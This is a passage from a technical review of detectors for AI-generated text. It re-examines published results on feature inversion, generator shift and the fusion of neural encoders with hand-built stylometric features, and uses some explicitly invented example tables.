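| General | ChatGPT | 0.990 | 0.938 | 0.264 |
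| Blogs | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.995 | 0.953 | 0.130 |
| Blogs | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.894 | 0.773 | 0.341 |
| Blogs | GPT-4o | 0.576 | 0.417 | 0.634 |
| Literature | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.332 | 0.366 | 0.552 |
| Literature | Qwen3-4B | 0.087 | 0.092 | 0.762 |

An AUROC of 0.087 means Fast-DetectGPT nearly always rated the author's own writing as more AI-like than the imitation. Reversing its scores would give 0.913, so the two kinds of text were still easy to separate.

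It is less clear that personalisation caused the reversal, because the generators changed as well. The general texts came from older models such as ChatGPT and BLOOMz, while the literary imitations came from base models, which have not been trained to answer as chatbots and tend to write less predictably. The human texts may have contributed too. Classic novels are widely available online, so the reference model was probably trained on many of the excerpts and would score them as unusually predictable. Gao and colleagues could test these explanations by having the same base models continue the same excerpts without the extra training on each author.

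The blog results come closer to isolating the effect of the generator. All the generators imitated the same bloggers from the same kind of prompt, at roughly the same length, and the human posts did not change. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC still ranged from 0.995 on Qwen2.5-72B to 0.576 on GPT-4o. The choice of generator can therefore greatly affect detectors based on predictability, even when little else changes.

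Gao and colleagues explain the reversals with what they call a feature-inversion trap, in which a feature separates human from AI text in opposite directions in the two settings. To find such a feature, they computed GPT-2 vectors for human and AI texts. Let $v_G$ be an AI vector minus a human vector for general texts, and $v_S$ the same difference for imitations. They looked for the direction $w$ that gives

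$$\min_{\lVert w \rVert = 1} \sum_i (w \cdot v_{G,i})(w \cdot v_{S,i})$$

A product is negative when the difference between AI and human text changes sign, so the direction with the minimum product has the strongest reversal. Because the method is designed to find a reversal, finding one is weak evidence that detectors depend on it.

The researchers therefore compared the direction with the detectors' results on 45 subsets of the data. For six of the seven detectors, AUROC had a rank correlation between −0.77 and −0.87 with the difference between AI and human text along the direction. But 20 of the subsets contain general texts and 25 contain imitations, so almost anything that distinguishes the two groups would correlate with the fall in AUROC. A further test supports their explanation better. They scrambled texts to remove the meaning and sorted them into two classes by position along the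 direction. The detectors could tell these classes apart, but not classes sorted at random or along an unrelated direction.

Gao and colleagues link the direction to how varied the text is. These detectors rely on human text being more varied than model text, but a model imitating an author may produce text that is more varied and less coherent than the original. Smirnov's typicality axis also ranked texts in reverse when he compared newer models with professional journalism, so trained detectors that inherit this signal may have the same weakness.

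### Changing only the model

A researcher can isolate the effect of a new model by giving the old and new models the same prompts and comparing the output of each with the same human texts. The AI texts should also match in length and layout, and the detector's threshold should stay fixed. Xia and colleagues came close to this design, but they reported overall accuracy, which combines missed AI texts with false positives.

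Matching the layout of texts from different generators also changes what a study measures. If a new chatbot uses fewer headings, its users will submit texts with fewer headings, and a school needs to know whether its detector can handle them. Removing all headings tests whether the detector can work from the wording alone. A full study needs to test texts both with their original layout and with the layout removed, and the second test needs a detector trained on texts without layout.

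The invented results below show the comparisons. Each threshold flags 5% of human texts from the original source.

| AI texts | Human texts | AI texts caught | Human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | Original source | 95% | 5% |
| New model, same prompts | Original source | 80% | 5% |
| Old model, new prompts | Original source | 88% | 5% |
| Old model | New source | 93% | 17% |
| New model | New source | 70% | 17% |
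| Old model, layout removed throughout | Original source | 92% | 5% |
| New model, layout removed throughout | Original source | 89% | 5% |
| New model, detector retrained on it | Original source | 90% | 5% |

Changing only the generator lowers AI recall by 15 percentage points. Without layout, the difference between the generators is only 3 points, so most of the loss comes from the new generator's formatting. Retraining the detector on the new generator's texts brings recall back to 90%, which recovers 10 of the 15 points. The other 5 may be lost because the new generator's texts overlap more with human writing.

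Many benchmarks compare only the old generator on the original source with the new generator on a new source, so they can't show how much of a drop in accuracy comes from the generator. In this comparison, balanced accuracy falls by 18.5 points, from 95% to 76.5%. Changing only the generator lowers it by 7.5 points, and changing only the source lowers it by 7. The remaining 4 points are lost only when both change.

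The false positive rate is also a check on the experiment. If the detector flags different human texts in the first two rows, the researcher has probably processed the two test sets differently.

Using the same prompts also makes the result more precise. Suppose there are 1,000 prompts, and the detector catches only the old model's text for 165 of them and only the new model's for 15. The difference is 150 texts, or 15 points, with a standard error of

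$$\frac{\sqrt{165 + 15 - 150^2/1000}}{1000} \approx 0.0125$$

This gives a 95% interval of about 12.5 to 17.5 points. The interval accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of prompts, so the researcher would need to repeat the test with several old and new models before generalizing to other new generators.

To compare textual with numerical features, a researcher would test both on every row, using the same training texts and type of classifier. Xia, Quaremba and their colleagues fine-tuned text detectors, Kirichenko trained his classifiers on hand-built features, and Gao's team focused on predictability scores, so their results can't show which kind of feature loses less performance when only the generator changes.

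## Experiments that combine text representations with hand-built features

A detector that combines text representations with hand-built features might lose less accuracy on a new generator if some of the hand-built features still work when the text representations fail. Hybrids did poorly in the 2025 PAN competition, but those entries differed from their rivals in many other ways. Training the same detector with and without the hand-built features is a better test, but few studies have run this test on an unseen generator.

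### How detectors combine features

The simplest method is to join the features to the text representation and train one classifier on the longer vector. If $h(x)$ is the text representation and $f(x)$ the list of hand-built features, a weighted sum becomes

$$p(x) = \sigma\big(w \cdot h(x) + v \cdot f(x) + b\big)$$

where $v$ holds the weights of the hand-built features. Su, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Research on AI-generated Chinese text detection method based on deep learning*, join 1,024 numbers from a Chinese RoBERTa to six measurements of punctuation and sentences. They replace the weighted sum with a two-layer network, which can learn combinations such as "few commas matter only if the sentences are long".

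Another method is attention over the features. A small network takes a text's feature values as input and assigns each feature a weight, so the same feature can count for more in one text than in another. In a text of two sentences, for example, the network could give little weight to the variation in sentence length.

The third method keeps the detectors separate and averages their scores:

$$s(x) = \alpha\, s_{\text{text}}(x) + (1-\alpha)\, s_{\text{features}}(x)$$

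With $\alpha = 0.7$, scores of 0.9 and 0.4 give a combined score of 0.75. The developer only has to choose $\alpha$, so a small validation set is enough.

Some developers train another classifier to combine the scores of separate detectors, which is called stacking. This classifier should train on scores for texts that the detectors did not train on, because detectors are overconfident about their own training texts. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Beyond Surface Cues*, use stacking to detect AI-written Korean text. They divide 47 hand-built features into five groups, such as word structure and levels of politeness, train a detector on each group, and combine the five scores with logistic regression. Typos harmed a single classifier trained on all 47 features far more than they harmed the stacked one.

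Kim and Lee's detector uses no text representation, so that result concerns only how to combine features. Keeping the parts separate also doesn't guarantee that the weights will suit a new generator. In their main experiment, all the AI training texts came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the combining classifier learned how much weight to give each group of features for that model.

### Choosing the weights

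In the earlier example with two signals, the new generator matches the old one on the shared signal but lacks the old one's artifact. Here, each signal is the score of a separate detector. The table gives results for four ways of weighting the two scores, with the threshold set as before.

| Weights (shared : artifact) | AUROC, old | AUROC, new | New AI texts caught | Human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
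| 1 : 2, fitted to the old generator | 0.991 | 0.682 | 16% | 5% |
| 1 : 1 | 0.988 | 0.773 | 30% | 6% |
| 2 : 1 | 0.971 | 0.829 | 50% | 9% |
| 1 : 0 | 0.856 | 0.856 | 77% | 23% |

Equal weights perform almost as well as fitted weights on the old generator and raise AUROC by 0.09 on the new one. Because the fitted weights still perform best on the old generator's texts, the developer has to choose the weights using texts from a generator that neither detector trained on.

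If the validation set gave the old and new generators equal importance, the 2:1 weights would have the highest average AUROC of the four, at 0.900. As with adding generators to the training data, this works only if the held-out generator lacks the artifact, so holding out several generators from different families is safer.

### When a second detector helps

We can calculate how good the second detector needs to be. Suppose the text detector and the feature-based detector have normally distributed scores, each with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. Let $\delta_T$ and $\delta_F$ be the gaps between their average scores for the new generator's texts and for human texts, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two scores within a class. The plain average of the scores then has

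$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\delta_T + \delta_F}{2\sqrt{1+\rho}}\right)$$

The text detector alone has an AUROC of $\Phi(\delta_T/\sqrt{2})$. As long as $\delta_T$ is positive, averaging improves on it when

$$\frac{\delta_F}{\delta_T} > \sqrt{2(1+\rho)} - 1$$

If the scores are uncorrelated, the features need a gap at least 41% as large as the text detector's. At a correlation of 0.5 they need 73%, and at a correlation of 1 they need a larger gap than the text detector's. These gaps are all measured on the new generator, so a feature that separated the old generator's texts perfectly is no use if it has no gap on the new one.

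The rule fits the results Shan and colleagues got when they averaged their 14-feature classifier with the neural detector EditLens. With AUROCs converted to gaps, the weaker detector was about half as strong as the better one at separating edited from generated text, and averaging raised AUROC from 0.98 to 0.99. At separating human from edited text, the weaker detector was 45% as strong, and averaging lowered AUROC from 0.97 to 0.94.

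Counting shared errors is a simple way to see whether two detectors overlap. On 1,740 blog posts, Madler's structural classifier made 29 errors and his style classifier made 101, and both misclassified 9 of the same posts. He treats this small overlap as evidence that they measure different signals. But if the errors were unrelated and spread evenly over the posts, only about two would coincide, so some posts seem to be difficult for both classifiers.

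Fusion can also limit the losses when one detector fails on a new generator. Suppose two detectors with uncorrelated scores each rate the old generator's texts 3 standard deviations above human texts on average. A new generator eliminates this gap for the text detector but leaves it intact for the feature-based detector. With thresholds halfway between the old averages, the text detector catches 7% of the new AI texts, the feature-based detector 93%, and the average of the two 50%. Because the developer doesn't know in advance which detector will fail, fusion avoids the risk of relying only on that one, but it catches far fewer texts than the detector that still works.

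### When both detectors rely on the same artifact

Combining a text encoder with hand-built features doesn't protect against a new generator if both rely on the same habit of the old one. For example, a fine-tuned encoder might learn that ChatGPT restates the question, while a hand-built feature counts the words that the answer's first sentence shares with the question.

Suppose each detector again has a gap of 3 on the old generator, but their scores have a correlation of 0.5. Each reaches an AUROC of 0.983 alone, and their average reaches 0.993 because averaging cancels some of the random error in measuring the habit, so a developer would see a real improvement in validation. If a new generator doesn't restate the question, both gaps fall to zero, and the AUROC of each detector and of their average falls to 0.5. At the old threshold, the average flags only 4% of the new AI texts, the same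 percentage as for human texts.

None of the ensembles Smirnov tested could detect text from new generators without also wrongly flagging formal human writing. He attributes this to a single direction in the encoder that both transfers to new generators and flags formal prose. If he is right, adding another detector that measures predictability would reinforce the error.

Each added feature is another measurement that a change of domain can shift, so even a fusion that ranks texts well can fail at a fixed threshold. If a website strips the line breaks from its users' posts, and this adds 2 to every text's score on the feature-based detector, AUROC doesn't change because human and AI texts shift equally. But the average of the two uncorrelated detectors with gaps of 3 would then flag 24% of human texts, up from 2%.

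### Attention over 30 features

*Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* is one of the most detailed tests of attention over features. Its researchers trained their detectors on HC3 PLUS, which adds paraphrases, translations and summaries to the HC3 question-and-answer data. The training set has 74,020 human texts and 74,020 texts from ChatGPT, the only generator.

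The researchers began with 62 features, scored each by how closely it related to the human and AI labels in the training data, and kept the top 30. This avoids using the test data, but it favours features that separate ChatGPT from people, whether or not those features work for other generators.

The attention module passes the 30 values $f$ through a small network, which returns 30 numbers $u(f)$. A softmax function turns these into positive weights that add up to 1, and the module multiplies each feature by its weight:

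$$a = \text{softmax}\big(u(f)\big), \qquad \bar{f}_i = a_i f_i$$

Another layer turns the weighted features into 128 numbers and joins them to the encoder's 768, and a final network classifies the text using all 896. The attention weights can vary from text to text, but the module learned how to set them from ChatGPT's texts alone, so it could not learn which features would still work on BLOOMZ or LLaMA.

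The researchers set each detector's threshold on HC3 PLUS validation data, then tested the detectors on the English part of M4, which has 12,583 human texts and 66,183 AI texts from eight generators, including ChatGPT. The table gives balanced accuracy for BERT with and without the features.

| M4 domain | BERT | BERT with features | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 87.4% | 90.0% | 2.6 |
| How-to articles | 80.7% | 81.3% | 0.6 |
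| Reddit | 85.8% | 86.4% | 0.6 |
| Scientific abstracts | 69.4% | 75.6% | 6.2 |
| Peer reviews | 74.9% | 76.3% | 1.4 |
| Average | 79.6% | 81.9% | 2.3 |

The features helped in every domain, but more than half of the total gain came from scientific abstracts. Plain BERT's main problem there was that it flagged 41.5% of human texts as AI-generated.

We pooled the published recalls, weighting them by the number of texts. Adding the features raised BERT's recall on human text from 86.0% to 93.0% but lowered its recall on AI text from 75.2% to 72.8%. The overall gain therefore came from fewer false accusations, while the fused detector missed slightly more AI text. That may be a worthwhile trade, but if the features had helped BERT recognise new generators, we would expect its recall on AI text to have risen.

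The gain may also be partly due to chance. The researchers trained their DeBERTa detector five times with different random seeds, and its balanced accuracy on M4 had a standard deviation of 1.04 points. If BERT's accuracy varies as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so a gain of 2.3 points is not much larger than chance could produce.

### The missing DeBERTa baseline

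The researchers also added the features to DeBERTa, and this detector averaged 82.4% on M4. They list DeBERTa without the features among the models they evaluate, but report no results for it. The detector differs from plain BERT in both its encoder and the added features, so we can't attribute the difference in their scores to the features.

The results by generator suggest that the encoder matters a great deal. Both detectors in this table use the same 30 features.

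| Texts in M4 | BERT with features | DeBERTa with features |
|---|---|---|
| Human, correctly recognised | 93.0% | 69.4% |
| ChatGPT, caught | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| Cohere | 90.2% | 98.2% |
| Davinci | 84.7% | 95.5% |
| FLAN-T5 | 80.3% | 93.2% |
| Dolly | 65.4% | 87.0% |
| Dolly 2 | 48.8% | 69.8% |
| BLOOMZ | 29.8% | 79.8% |
| LLaMA | 12.8% | 95.2% |

DeBERTa detects more text from every generator than BERT does, but it flags 31% of human texts, compared with 7% for BERT. Some of its higher recall comes from labeling more texts as AI overall. A fair comparison would set both thresholds to flag the same share of human texts, but the paper doesn't report one.

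The 82-point difference on LLaMA, which looks like the clearest sign of transfer to a new generator, may reflect plain BERT's trouble with the type of text as much as with LLaMA. LLaMA supplied only 586 of the texts, all of them peer reviews, and plain BERT missed half of all the AI peer reviews while flagging none of the human ones.

The researchers then adjusted the DeBERTa detector's training so that errors on human texts counted 1.5 times as much. The best configuration used a threshold of 0.60 and had a human recall of 81.4% and an AI recall of 90.6%. Its recall on BLOOMZ rose to 94.6%, while its recall on Dolly fell from 87.0% to 73.5%. Changes to the training thus moved recall on individual generators by about 14 points in either direction, even though the encoder and features stayed the same. Across the five seeds, human recall had a standard deviation of 4.6 points.

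### Removing groups of features

To find out which features mattered, the researchers removed one feature group at a time from the DeBERTa detector. They also tested each of four groups on its own.

| Group | Change when removed | Balanced accuracy with this group only |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | −1.65 | 83.2% |
| Vocabulary | −1.52 | |
| Stylometric | −1.04 | |
| Perplexity | −0.79 | 80.8% |
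| Coherence | | 82.9% |
| Repetition | | 81.7% |

The drops in the ablations are too small to support the researchers' conclusion that readability and vocabulary contribute most to transfer. They range from 0.79 to 1.65 points, close to the variation between seeds, and the researchers don't say that they repeated the ablations with several seeds.

The table also lacks a row for DeBERTa without any of the features. With only the readability features, the detector scored 83.2%, the same as the average of the full detector's five runs. Either the six readability formulas help as much as all 30 features, or DeBERTa would score about as well without any. Testing DeBERTa alone would have shown which explanation is correct.

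The results on another dataset, the AI-Text-Detection-Pile, also provide little evidence that the features help. The best DeBERTa configuration had an AUROC of 0.815 and flagged 44% of human texts as AI-generated, while BERT without the features had an AUROC of 0.876. BERT improved when the researchers added the features, so DeBERTa's weak result probably has more to do with the model or its training than with the features.

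### Two tests with Gemini

The same researchers tested the best DeBERTa configuration on newer generators at its fixed threshold. It caught 99.6% of 23,463 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash gave to HC3 PLUS questions, but only 82.7% of 1,000 answers by Gemini 3.0 Pro. With 1,000 texts, chance could explain a difference of two or three percentage points, but not the 17-point drop seen here.

However, the two test sets differ in more than the model. The paper calls the Gemini 3.0 Pro test a "harder setting" but does not specify whether it used the same questions. The setting can affect recall even with the same model, since recall on Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 99.6% to 93.3% when it wrote academic text instead.

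Neither test of Gemini's answers includes human texts or a detector without the features. The results show that a detector trained on text from one 2023 ChatGPT model can catch most of the text from two later Gemini models, but they don't show that the features helped. In the academic test, which did include human texts, the detector flagged 24% of them as AI-generated.

### DeBERTa with and without the features

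Some of the same researchers ran the missing comparison in a later paper, *DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026). They trained a larger DeBERTa on 1.55 million texts from several benchmarks, with and without 30 hand-built features. They also replaced the attention module with a gate, a single number between 0 and 1 that scales the whole feature vector.

They repeated the comparison with unusual characters removed from the training texts, the test texts, both or neither. The table gives the share of AI texts caught on RAID's hidden test at two false positive rates.

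| Texts cleaned | 1%, with features | 1%, without | 5%, with features | 5%, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and test | 87.5% | 94.5% | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Training only | 75.6% | 79.5% | 92.8% | 86.1% |
| Neither | 93.6% | 93.8% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Test only | 94.7% | 96.6% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, the features lowered detection in all four conditions. At 5%, they had no effect in the best condition and almost none in two others, but raised detection by nearly seven points in the fourth. Cleaning the training texts for that condition had removed examples of some of the attacks in the test, so the features may have helped the encoder with disguised text that it had not learned to handle.

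Mady and colleagues call the feature branch "inert in distribution and harmful outside it" and leave it out of their final detector. The RAID results support only the claim that it is inert in distribution, because the training data included texts from all of RAID's generators. The results don't prove that the features were useless in the earlier study, which used a smaller encoder and about a tenth as many training texts from a single generator. But they make it much harder to assume that the features explain the earlier DeBERTa results.

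### Whether the gain justifies the cost

Hand-built features can take longer to compute than the text representation. In *Multi-Hierarchical Feature Detection for Large Language Model Generated Text*, Zhang and Xie (2025) ask whether the extra accuracy justifies the extra computing time. Their detector uses attention to weight three groups of features: DeBERTa's text representation, grammatical features from a parser, and word probabilities from GPT-2.

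The experiments used two small datasets of about 1,570 items each. Wiki-HC has questions and answers about geography, biology, physics and chess, and HC3-ALL is a sample of HC3. The table gives accuracy and lists the training dataset first.

| Detector | Wiki-HC to Wiki-HC | HC3-ALL to HC3-ALL | Wiki-HC to HC3-ALL | HC3-ALL to Wiki-HC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 89.3% | 89.8% | 82.2% | 80.9% |
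| Combined detector | 89.7% | 90.3% | 84.6% | 83.7% |
| Log-probability only | 88.3% | 87.6% | 83.5% | 85.3% |

On familiar data, the combined detector gains 0.4 or 0.5 points over BERT, less than the uncertainty of about one point that Zhang and Xie report. It takes 485 milliseconds per text, 4.2 times as long as BERT's 115, and uses three times as much memory. Parsing accounts for 180 milliseconds and GPT-2 for 125, while DeBERTa takes 120.

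They conclude that simple BERT detectors are already about as good as is practical, and that adding features isn't worth the extra processing time. But in the two crossed tests, the combined detector's average lead over BERT grows to 2.6 points. The combined detector would take 81 minutes to check 10,000 essays, compared with 19 for BERT, so a school would have little reason to reject it for its speed alone if it made fewer false accusations.

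The log-probability detector's result is stronger evidence against the combination. This detector uses one measure of how predictable the text is and averages 84.4% in the crossed tests, slightly above the combined detector's 84.2%. The combined detector also includes GPT-2's probabilities, which could account for its whole advantage over BERT. If so, DeBERTa and the parser add computation without improving transfer.

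In the study's ablations, the DeBERTa part of the system scored 84.8% alone and 89.7% with the grammatical and statistical features added. A developer could conclude from this that the features help a lot, the opposite of what the comparison with BERT suggests. The gain of 4.9 points is more than ten times the gain over BERT because the DeBERTa part was much weaker than the separate BERT detector. The features may have made up for an encoder that trained badly on so few texts.

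None of these experiments tests a new generator directly. The crossed tests change the dataset, and ChatGPT wrote all the AI answers in at least one of the two. Zhang and Xie don't report false positives and missed AI texts separately for these tests, so we can't tell which kind of error the features reduced.

### Joining six punctuation and sentence features

Su and colleagues report a larger gain from fewer features. Their fused detector reached 96.9% accuracy, compared with 93.1% for RoBERTa, but part of that difference comes from the two-layer classifier. With the same classifier and no hand-built features, RoBERTa reached 94.3%, so the features added 2.7 points.

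Nearly all of the gain from the six hand-built features seems to depend on variation in sentence length. Without that feature, accuracy fell to 94.1%, slightly lower than with none of the six. Removing any other feature lowered accuracy by less than one point. The test set was a random fifth of the same collection, so these results measure performance on familiar sources and generators.

The researchers then tested the fused detector on academic abstracts written by DeepSeek R1, Phi-4 and Qwen 2.5, whose texts were not used in training. They used 4,000 abstracts from each model and the same 4,000 human abstracts.

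| Generator | Accuracy | AI texts caught | Human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 91.2% | 97.4% | 15% |
| Phi-4 | 92.5% | 100% | 15% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 88.9% | 92.9% | 15% |

The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall. Its value stays the same because the human texts are the same each time. Most of the errors are false positives. The detector wrongly flags 15% of human abstracts even in the test with Phi-4, where it catches every AI text. The paper reports no results on these models for RoBERTa without the features, so we don't know whether the features helped or caused some of the false positives.

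The hand-built features may partly lead the detector to treat longer abstracts as AI-written. The researchers call four of these features densities, but the formulas count punctuation marks without dividing by length, and another feature counts sentences. The researchers asked the models for abstracts of 300 to 400 words. The AI abstracts that the detector caught averaged 10.9 sentences, compared with 4.6 for the human abstracts it recognised and 6.0 for those it wrongly flagged. If the detector does rely partly on length, a student could evade it by asking a model for a shorter abstract.

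### Averaging three detectors

Kristanto and colleagues average the outputs of three detectors: a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a random forest with five hand-built features, and a probability-based detector. The hand-built features are type-token ratio, sentence-length variation, the depth of grammatical trees, the use of common words, and a simple form of perplexity. The probability-based detector makes 20 slightly altered copies of a text and checks whether GPT-2 assigns the original a higher probability than the copies, which is more often true of AI text.

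The three weights must be zero or more and add up to 1. The set of all such weights is called the probability simplex, which gives the method its name. The researchers tried every combination in steps of 0.05, 231 in all, and kept the one with the best F1 on validation data. The chosen weights were usually close to 0.55 for RoBERTa, 0.30 for the probability-based detector and 0.15 for the hand-built features.

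The validation data made this a better test of the weights than usual. RoBERTa and the random forest had trained on AI texts from GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2, while the AI texts in the validation set came from GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, which was new to both detectors. The human validation texts were student essays, whereas the detectors had trained on news, encyclopedia articles and scientific abstracts.

The test set contained 5,000 human passages from scientific papers and 5,000 AI texts, written by GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus or paraphrased by a program called PEGASUS.

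| Detector | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built features | 78.5% | 0.850 |
| Probability-based | 87.1% | 0.925 |
| RoBERTa | 89.2% | 0.945 |
| Equal weights | 92.5% | 0.967 |
| Chosen weights | 94.2% | 0.978 |
| Without the hand-built features | 92.0% | 0.969 |

Equal weights provide two thirds of the gain over RoBERTa. Choosing the weights adds another 1.7 points, but the exact values matter little. Accuracy stayed above 93.5% when the researchers changed each weight by up to 0.15. A logistic regression trained to combine the scores did no better overall and sometimes overfitted the validation data, especially when the validation and test generators differed.

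The hand-built features add 2.2 points to the ensemble, although they are weak on their own. They again help most clearly on human text. Without them, the ensemble flagged 8.6% of a sample of human scientific texts as AI-written, while the full ensemble flagged 5.8%. The paper gives no results by generator for the ensemble without these features, so we can't tell whether they also helped it detect text from GPT-4 or Claude.

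The published recall figures are inconsistent. The ensemble's overall recall is given as 93.1%, but it caught 91.6% of GPT-4's texts, 90.9% of Claude's and 87.3% of the paraphrased ones, and an average can't be higher than all of its parts. Weighting these figures by the number of texts gives an overall recall of 90.6% for the ensemble, and the same calculation gives 84.5% for RoBERTa instead of the reported 90.1%. Combined with the false positive rates on scientific text, the recalculated recalls give an accuracy of about 92.4% for the ensemble and 87.8% for RoBERTa. The ensemble still leads by nearly five points, so the inconsistency doesn't overturn the main result.

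The paper's mathematical guarantees support the ensemble less strongly than its experiment does. One is that some choice of weights makes the worst-case error no higher than that of the best single detector. Giving that detector all the weight achieves this, so the guarantee doesn't imply any improvement. Another is that the right weights make the ensemble's scores less variable than any single detector's, provided that the detectors are not perfectly correlated, but that condition isn't sufficient. If two detectors have standard deviations of 1 and 3 and a correlation of 0.5, giving the second any weight raises the variance above that of the first.

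### Using features to set the threshold

*MoSEs* (2025) uses a text's hand-built features to choose the detection threshold for that text instead of including them in the score. A formal essay, for example, could need a higher score than a casual forum post before the detector calls it AI. This addresses the problem of formal human writing more directly than averaging does, because the detector uses the features to estimate what is normal for a type of text, not as evidence of AI authorship.

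The method improved accuracy on texts from unseen models in all four sources tested.

| Source of the texts | One fixed threshold | Threshold set by features |
|---|---|---|
| CMV | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| SciXGen | 91.0% | 92.0% |
| WP | 87.0% | 97.5% |
| XSum | 79.5% | 88.0% |

The gains range from 1 point to more than 10, but overall accuracy doesn't show whether they came from catching more AI text or from wrongly flagging less human text. If people wrote most of the formal texts used to fit a rule that sets thresholds, the rule would raise the threshold for flagging formal writing. The detector would then be more likely to miss text from a new generator with a formal style.
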